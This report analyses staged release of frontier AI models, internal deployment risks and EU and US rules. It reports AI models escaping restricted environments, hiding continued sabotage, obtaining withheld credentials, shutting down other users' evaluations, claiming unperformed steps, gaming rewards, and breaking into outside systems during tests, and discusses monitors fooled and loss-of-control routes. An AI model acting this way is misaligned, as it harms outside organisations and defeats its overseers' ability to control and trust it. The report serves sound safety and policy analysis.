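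The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, 15 more than in September. The ledger and the dashboard already disagreed then. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger in September and 421 on the dashboard. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed about 200 more flaws by November. The dashboard is probably the better guide to progress, but outsiders can check the ledger more easily. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

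VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Every false report takes time that maintainers could spend repairing real flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received 34 reports from a scanner that Anthropic launched in October. They rejected 19, accepted six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. The reports have since been published. Security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but the scanner leaves more of that checking to maintainers.

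VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been overstated. But we would also expect few attacks if maintainers fixed most of these flaws before attackers heard of them. We can't tell the two explanations apart without comparing these flaws with similar ones that other people found.

A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* reports that in August Michael Duffy, the acting US federal chief information security officer, warned that the backlog of unrepaired flaws was larger than ever.

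There is little sign that the limited stage caused harm. In its September threat report, described earlier, Anthropic found no misuse of Mythos models apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. But Anthropic only began keeping all traffic on these models in June, so it may have had less evidence for the first nine weeks. Attackers also had other models. In the same period, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Google concluded with high confidence that attackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw to get round two-factor login.

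The invented figures from earlier can help judge whether the delay was worthwhile. A nine-week delay loses 0.1 × 63 = 6.3. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.05 and the permanent harm is 200, repairs would have to prevent 63% of that harm to justify the wait. But tests had already shown what Mythos Preview could do, which supports using a higher chance. If it is 0.5, repairs need to prevent only 6.3% of the harm. Repairing a few hundred open-source flaws and 271 in a major browser could plausibly achieve that, though some flaws matter far more than others. The nine weeks also gave Anthropic time to build its filters, which may have protected people more than the repairs did.

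### Who gets protected first

A limited release lets a private company decide whose systems become safer first. The launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were mostly large US technology companies, and power, water and healthcare were poorly represented until June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access two months after the launch. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that smaller banks without access got findings second-hand, and that an earlier rule had kept findings inside the programme.

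Anthropic chose partners whose software many other people rely on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the June partners could affect more than 100 million people. This choice is a sensible way to use 200 places, because a repair to Firefox protects everyone who updates it. It does much less for a hospital that runs its own unusual software. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such projects, which would take some of these choices away from the company selling the model.

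OpenAI uses a similar system. Axios reports that the company gives unrestricted access to its models for cyber work only to vetted security researchers, government partners and companies. The main difference was timing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, the same month that Anthropic began its limited release of Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute counted both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Anthropic's nine-week delay therefore did not keep all models of this class from the public, although the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards.

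Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as investigating attacks, Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems, and Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards. The Hacker News reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. Without special access, the filters blocked every task on the first request. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards.

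On these tasks, vetting was the only protection left at the Red Team level. A criminal who stole an approved account would face no filter, and stolen access has already caused trouble, as it did when the activist attacked European parties. A developer that widens access to be fair also has more accounts to protect.

### Whether tests should remain the main safeguard

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) think Mythos Preview shows that developers rely too heavily on testing before release. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, they accept that such testing is necessary but argue that it "cannot be the center of gravity for control". They would put more weight on staged release, live monitoring, plans for handling incidents, and "recurrent authorization".

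A released model normally stays available until someone decides to withdraw it. Under recurrent authorisation, permission would expire at set intervals, such as every few months, and the model would stay available only if someone reviewed the latest evidence and decided to continue.

The evidence comes mainly from how Mythos Preview behaved. An early version escaped a restricted environment and then publicised its method on public websites. The most worrying conduct appeared only during monitored use inside the company, after a short review had found no reason to stop. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model did not start sabotaging research on its own. But when testers gave it a task in which sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage twice as often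 as earlier models did and usually hid what it was doing.

This is a good argument against relying on short tests to establish how a model will behave, but a weaker one against relying on them to establish what it can do. Anthropic identified the danger of Mythos Preview's hacking skills by testing them before any outsider had access, and released the model in stages because of what it found. Without those tests, the company might have learned of the danger from an attack. Verma and Tkeshelashvili's approach also requires a developer that can see how people use its model and cut off their access, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights.

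### When there is no later stage

A developer cannot recall published weights, and users can often train away a model's refusals, though sometimes they don't need to. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got round this by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

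The test before publication therefore has to cover what people might do to the model afterwards. OpenAI attempted this in 2025, before publishing gpt-oss. Its researchers trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then compared it with open-weight models already available. They found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability that anyone could download but would not substantially advance it.

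Comparing a new model's risks with those of models already public is reasonable for one release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. It works less well over a series of releases, because small increases in risk can add up unnoticed unless developers also use a fixed baseline, as Anthropic does for its biology threshold.

An open-weight developer can still insert a stage before publication by first running the model on its own servers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model in between. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported results on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack:

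| Model | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Best US closed models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

One success in ten is concerning because an attacker can keep trying. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected networks. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control in any of 41 exploit-writing tests, while the best models succeeded in an average of 20. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting any of this. The stage gave defenders a few days' warning, but the company still published the weights, as TechInformed confirms.

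### How much time the gap leaves

AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the closed model that each one matches and comparing release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
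| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI is more confident in the results from the short tasks than in those from the simulated networks, because it has only a few of the networks. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It also warns that the results don't predict how soon open models will match the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

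If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model with Mythos Preview's abilities would appear between early August and early November 2026. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

This gap limits how much time any staged release can give defenders. Serious open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and by convention the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing details so that users can update, for a total of about 59 days. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after four months, defenders have to find and report a flaw within about the first two months to finish this process in time. If it arrives after seven months, they have about five.

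By 2 November, almost seven months after Mythos Preview's launch, about 28,000 of the possible open-source flaws had reached neither an outside reviewer nor a maintainer. Holding the model back longer would have done little to protect that software once attackers could download a similar model. More reviewers and paid maintainers would have helped more, because defenders could then have fixed more flaws, however much time they had.

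A limited release might also lengthen the gap. Competitors can train their models on a released model's answers, as Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing, and they have less to copy when only 50 organisations have access. Nobody has measured this effect.

### The case for publishing weights

Open weights cannot be recalled once released, which makes them dangerous but also dependable. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, defenders who used them lost access overnight. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 became popular while both were still unavailable. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever a government or developer decides, and can run it without sending patient records to another company.

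Open weights also partly address the complaint about who gets protected first, because nobody has to apply for access. Open-weight models can be much cheaper too. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was also less capable. Small organisations could use cheap models to check their own systems, though attackers benefit from the same prices. Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

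Few people defend publishing every model regardless of its abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for selective openness, with measures taken now so that developers can still publish models safely when they become more capable and harder to govern. The case for publishing weights is strongest for models that add little to what attackers can already download, because the benefits are large and the extra danger is small. It is much weaker for a model like Mythos Preview in April 2026. Publishing its weights would have given attackers and defenders access on the same day, when a serious flaw took two weeks to patch and the model could turn a known flaw into a working attack in about half an hour.

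## Dangers that arise before any release

Releasing a model in stages controls which outsiders can use it. It doesn't address dangers inside the company, where staff and automated systems may already have used the model for weeks. Checks done at release come too late to prevent harm from that earlier use.

### Why release may be the wrong line to guard

Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before they sell them, because these products mainly endanger the people who use them. In January 2025, METR argued that frontier models are different, because a developer can put the public at risk just by possessing one or using it internally. It named three harms that a check at release does not prevent:

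- Someone may steal the model and use it to do harm.
- Employees may misuse the model, or a few people may decide in secret how to use a very powerful system.
- The model may pursue goals that nobody intended during training or internal use, and might even persuade people to help it.

Researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take strict precautions long before anyone uses the results. METR wants similar rules for models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons.

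In the earlier calculation, all harm began at release. Suppose instead that a share u of the harm from a dangerous model happens before release. In the case with permanent harm of 200, a test just before release prevents harm of 6.6 × (1 − u), while the loss from delay is still 3. The test is worthwhile only if u is below about 55%. An equally good test before internal use would prevent the full 6.6, apart from any harm that begins during training.

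METR wants companies to keep testing models before release, because these tests can keep outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or weapons. It emphasised other measures partly because companies had neglected them. At a minimum, it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wants them to secure the weights of their current models before they build more powerful ones.

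A company may also have reasons never to release its best model. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), points out that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company whose model can do their work could use it to extend its lead, and might release less to keep that advantage. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems remain in service, in which case release checks would never apply to them.

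Stix and colleagues proposed that companies test models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals, before internal use begins. Companies would also limit which employees can use the most advanced models and set up two internal bodies to oversee that use. The researchers acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about internal use in 2025, but they found that many existing and proposed laws could be read to cover it.

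### Six weeks inside Anthropic

This stage is documented in unusual detail for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic made an early version widely available to its staff on 24 February 2026, 42 days before it announced the model. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as tests during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview was so much better than those models that Anthropic first held a 24-hour review, mainly to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems.

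During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of the coding tools that would let it act on its own. Specialists in alignment, security and the model's internal workings ran about a dozen checks at once. They simulated situations that might provoke misbehaviour, and repeated some of them while suppressing the model's internal signals that it was aware of being tested. They tested whether it could evade safeguards or deliberately underperform, and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. Security experts also tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important security keys, but it refused.

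The review found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not. But the reviewers found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. It also posted an employee's internal technical material on a public website. In several cases it obtained login details that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Early versions appeared to break a rule knowingly and then hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Almost all the incidents, including the most severe, involved early versions, and Anthropic adjusted its training in response.

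The review missed this behaviour partly because it was rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate. The worst behaviour also tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to simulate. A longer review would help testers find rare behaviour, but it would not completely solve the simulation problem, because a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of a whole company's work.

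Even so, Anthropic's review was probably worthwhile. In the invented example with permanent harm, the expected harm from a new model is 11. If delaying internal work by a day counts as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale, preventing just 1% of the expected harm would justify a one-day review. Anthropic plans to repeat the review with future models and run more tests inside the tools that staff use.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk. The company compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice's because they hire the guide for harder climbs. Staff gave Mythos Preview more access and supervised it less often because it was reliable. Greater capability can therefore make internal use more dangerous even as behaviour improves. For example, if a model misbehaves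 half as often, but staff use it three times as much and each incident does twice the damage, total harm triples.

Some problems began even earlier, during training. In about 0.01% of its training episodes, the model bypassed network restrictions and downloaded material from the internet that helped it cheat on its task. A review before internal use comes too late to prevent this, but monitoring during training can catch it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company undid three days of training in February after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards, then changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier snapshot.

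### Tests that harmed outsiders

In the summer of 2026, two developers and a government institute discovered that models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

| Tester | When it happened | When the tester made it public | Outcome | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | 21 July | Models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Locked away the main model, paused some training and delayed GPT-6 Astra |
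| Anthropic | One case in January 2026, the earliest of the others in April | Three cases on 30 July, the fourth in September | Models broke into outside organisations' systems, in one case reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data | Stopped cyber tests on 23 July and had resumed them under new rules by 31 August |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | 4 August | Models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with no evidence of real-world harm | Ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and began to tighten its controls |

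OpenAI (2026) describes the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face as a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a release check would not have covered it. Stix and colleagues had warned about this kind of model a year earlier.

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the incident. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

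OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had already been monitoring most of its internal coding agents in a similar way, but not the tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

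OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases from a review of 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic (2026) found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model on 5 February, so customers had been using it for about six months before the company learned of the incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

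AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in its tests to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the actions targeted real people. After ending the runs, the institute disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. At least some testing had resumed by 28 September, when AISI published results from simulations with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 October it published an account of its new security measures and the work still to do.

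In the most serious case, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. That makes it hard to believe this case was a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new models, which Out-Law, a legal news service, reports some commentators suspected.

These incidents are strong evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had turned off safeguards and told the models to hack something. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth.

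### Safety conditions for dangerous tests

A test of hacking ability has several features that make an accident more likely. Testers remove the safeguards and choose tasks that reward persistence and ingenuity. They then run the test hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will probably appear. Because a capability test can itself cause harm, it needs its own safety conditions.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to such conditions:

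1. Run the test in an isolated environment, by default without internet access, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
2. Let the model look for weaknesses in that environment first, under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it gets out.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution.
4. Tell the model what it may and may not do. An instruction not to use the internet is better than a statement that there is no internet access, because the statement may turn out to be false.
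5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end the run if the model goes beyond its limits.

Good evidence supports the third condition. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Testers still need very hard tasks to find the upper limit of a model's ability, and they may not always know whether a task can be solved. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task appears impossible.

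Isolating a model from the internet can make a test less accurate, because the model may look less capable than it is. AISI had allowed internet access because a skilled human attacker would have it. Anthropic will still consider allowing access for some tests if it can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the test's limits. However, monitoring can fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the case involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

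These precautions take time from evaluators who may have only a week or two, but skipping them could be much worse. In the example with permanent harm, testing produced a net gain of 3.6. A 1% chance that the test itself causes harm of 20 reduces that gain by only 0.2. But a 2% chance of causing harm of 200 amounts to an expected harm of 4, so the test does more harm than good. As models become more capable, testers need better containment just to preserve the benefit of testing.

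Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and helped write its report on internal use, argues more broadly that a capable model with bad goals will already do harm during training or internal tests. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Hobbhahn wrote on X, according to Axios. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training.

The summer's incidents largely support Hobbhahn on harm that a model does on its own, but release still matters a great deal for misuse by outsiders. The group in Yemen that used Claude for rocket software and the spies who used it against about 30 organisations both needed access to a released model. A developer that moved all its testing into the training period would also miss weaknesses in filters it built later.

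### Unreleased models that help to build the next one

The argument for earlier checks is stronger if models do AI research. A company might use an unreleased model to write the training code, data and tests for its successor. If the model secretly pursued goals of its own, it could build them into the successor or hide them from the people checking it. A check when the successor was ready for release would come too late to prevent this, and might rely on tests the first model had helped design.

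Stix and colleagues describe this as a route to loss of control, because the model could gain computing power and access to systems while doing its assigned research. They also warn that even with an obedient model, a company whose research sped up dramatically in secret could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before governments noticed.

Neither had happened when Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April. The model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing research. It concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, although it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

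A milder version of the problem has already appeared, because checking has struggled to keep up with development. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) faster than it could vet them. It stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat.

Flaws like these can affect the finished model. As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not do this to the same degree. If AI produced more of this training material, staff would have more to check in less time, and a fault they missed could affect the next model before anyone considered releasing it.

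### How delaying release could backfire

If the main danger lies inside the company, stricter rules at release might make things worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from June 2026, tentatively argues that companies should not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use.

According to this argument, the model a company uses to automate its research largely determines the goals of later, more powerful models. A release check would probably fail once one of those later models could seize control. The model might be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre its opponents politically or escape, and competition would push the company to release it anyway. Delaying release would therefore give little protection against this danger while the company kept improving its private models.

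Delay also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can use. Outside researchers have weaker models to study, the public and politicians may not realise how far AI has advanced, and power becomes more concentrated. The public waited 15 weeks from the start of Mythos Preview's internal use until Fable 5 offered similar abilities. At the rate METR measured, the longest tasks AI can complete roughly double in length in that time. If automated research doubled that rate, their length would nearly quadruple.

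The author accepts several arguments for delaying release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and release helps competitors, who can use the model for their own research or train on its answers. The author thinks this help may be the biggest drawback of release. A delay could also be a first step towards slowing development itself.

The author would have released Mythos soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But serious harm can fall short of global catastrophe, and early release would have given attackers the model before Mozilla and others had finished their repairs. The case against delay is more convincing for a model whose main danger is that its developer will use it to race ahead in secret.

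OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident met at least part of the post's condition. Besides delaying Astra, the company paused some training of the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It therefore gave up some progress that would have widened the gap.

Another concern in the post is that making companies pay for harm would delay release without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm. The Hugging Face break-in weakens this objection, because an internal test directly harmed another company. A developer that expects to pay for such damage has a reason to be careful long before release. Axios reports that since the break-in, the Alabama attorney general's office has demanded documents from OpenAI as part of an investigation.

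### Disclosure without release

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. The public could read about its hacking skills and worst behaviour, but only selected partners could use it. When the card was published, Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for six weeks. The public learned of OpenAI's research model only after it had broken into another company.

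METR wants companies to disclose the dangerous capabilities of unreleased models and how they decide whether to build more powerful ones. In its example, people who know that a company can generate extremely realistic images can be suitably sceptical of the images they see, even if the company has not released the tool. METR also calls for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, because outsiders otherwise have little way to check what a company tells them. It accepts that companies should keep some details private, since secrecy gives a little protection against theft.

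Stix and colleagues go further and propose that companies prepare a system card for selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins. That would warn officials earlier than Anthropic's April publication did, but it would not inform the public or help outside researchers who need to work with the model itself.

*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that giving access to selected researchers, officials and businesses would provide some of the benefits of release, but argues that it would miss most of them. Many people understand what a model can do only when they try it, and few will read a system card of more than 240 pages. Disclosure is therefore better at warning specialists and governments than at preparing society as a whole.

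The author prefers that a company release a model close to automating AI research before using it for that research. This would remove the company's head start, but it would also give the public access to the model before the company had seen how it behaved in long, monitored work. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour in that kind of work and changed the model's training before any wider release.

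## What governments require before and after release

Companies chose to make most of the checks described so far. Governments now require or request some of them, and the rules differ most in how they treat a model that only its developer uses. The table compares the main rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom.

| Rules | Before internal use | Before release | After release | Who checks | Can anyone block a model? |
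|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessment throughout development, under a written framework | Detailed report on the model to the EU's AI Office | Updated reports, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California: SB 53 | Published framework, and a review of risks before "extensive" internal use | Public report on the model | Incident reports within 15 days, and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | State officials receive reports, but cannot readily verify them | No |
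| New York: RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration with the state | Public report on the model | Incident reports within 72 hours, and the same quarterly summaries | A state office receives reports, but cannot readily verify them | No |
| US federal: Executive Order 14409 and White House demands | Nothing | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before limited release | Immediate incident reports, with no stated penalty | The National Security Agency decides which models the review covers | Not under the order, but the Commerce Department used export controls to do so in June 2026 |
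| UK | Nothing | Tests by agreement | Nothing | The AI Security Institute | No |

None of these rules makes every developer wait for official permission before a launch.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

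A Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act. They can sign it or comply in another way. A company that signs the code writes a framework that describes in general terms how it manages risk. When it puts a model on the market, it also gives the AI Office a model report with detailed test results. It does not have to wait for the office's approval.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how the European rules and several American ones applied to internal use in January 2026. They found that the Code handles changes to a model better than a fixed timetable would. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life and update the model report when its capabilities change materially, for example because it has been given new tools or more computing power. These requirements cover much of the improvement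 that can happen after a test.

But the company decides what counts as a material change. Suppose it makes ten changes in a year, each of which increases the length of the tasks its model can complete by 10%, and judges each one too small to report. By the end of the year, the model can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long. The Code also lets companies define their own levels of risk and decide which risks are acceptable, so it leaves them much the same discretion as their voluntary frameworks do.

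As published, the Code gives a company two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. According to Kwon and Casper, the duty to report applies throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it.

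It is less certain that the Act covers a model used only inside a company. The Act applies to models when a developer places them on the market, which sounds like a sale. Kwon and Casper nevertheless think it reaches most internal use in the EU, and they argue as follows:

1. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use".
2. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
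3. Internal use normally requires such a system, because staff connect the model to tools, code and company data.

The argument is plausible, but the same recital has an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that this exception covers its internal coding agent. The Commission could reply that an agent that helps build the next commercial model is essential to that product. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper do not think this exemption should cover a model that speeds up commercial development.

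This interpretation applies to internal use within the EU, so a company that used a model only at its offices in California might have no obligations to the EU until it offered the model to Europeans.

Kwon and Casper add that the AI Office would learn little about a model used only internally, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about scope, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the developer should owe the detailed report then too. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a cautious company would prepare the report before using a model internally.

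The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The Act as adopted lets the Commission demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

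This is the strongest formal power in the table, but the Commission would normally use it after a launch. Recalling an open-weight model could do little more than stop distribution from the developer's own site.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December and is due to take effect in 2027. The two laws treat internal use almost identically. Their main duties fall on large frontier developers, which California defines as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

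Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it.

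Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a limited release such as Project Glasswing appears to count as deployment even though the public can't use the model. Neither law requires a public report for a model that never leaves the company, so the research prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face would not have needed one.

Separate rules cover a company's internal use of its models. The company's framework must cover the risks of this use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company must also review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

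Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how long staff use a model, how many of them use it, how closely it is connected to company systems, or how far the company relies on its work. In February 2026, Anthropic decided to give most of its staff Claude Mythos Preview, which was probably extensive use on any of these readings. But if five researchers left an agent to run much of a company's training, the company could argue that this was not extensive use because so few people were involved, even though the risk would be great.

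Quarterly summaries can also arrive too late. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days, less than half a quarter, before the company gave it to outside partners, so a model could go from first internal use to limited release between two summaries. The summaries would still be useful for a model that a company kept to itself for a year, the case that most worried Apollo Research.

The laws differ more in what they require after an incident. New York gives a company 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives it 15 days. Both shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

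California defines such an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face break-in is hard to fit into these categories because it injured nobody and happened during a test of hacking ability. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it is far from clear that existing laws required OpenAI to report it. If the definition may not cover one of the most serious known incidents involving an unreleased model, state officials will probably not hear about many smaller ones that could have served as a warning.

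Each law has a useful provision that the other lacks. New York requires large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services and renew the registration every two years. Officials can use the register to see which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally. California protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. A model used only inside a company has no outside users to review it or complain about it, so an employee may be the only person able to warn officials.

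### Whether California can check what companies tell it

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims. The law is meant to generate evidence for later rules, which is one answer to the Collingridge dilemma and resembles Amodei's reasons for supporting disclosure laws as a first step.

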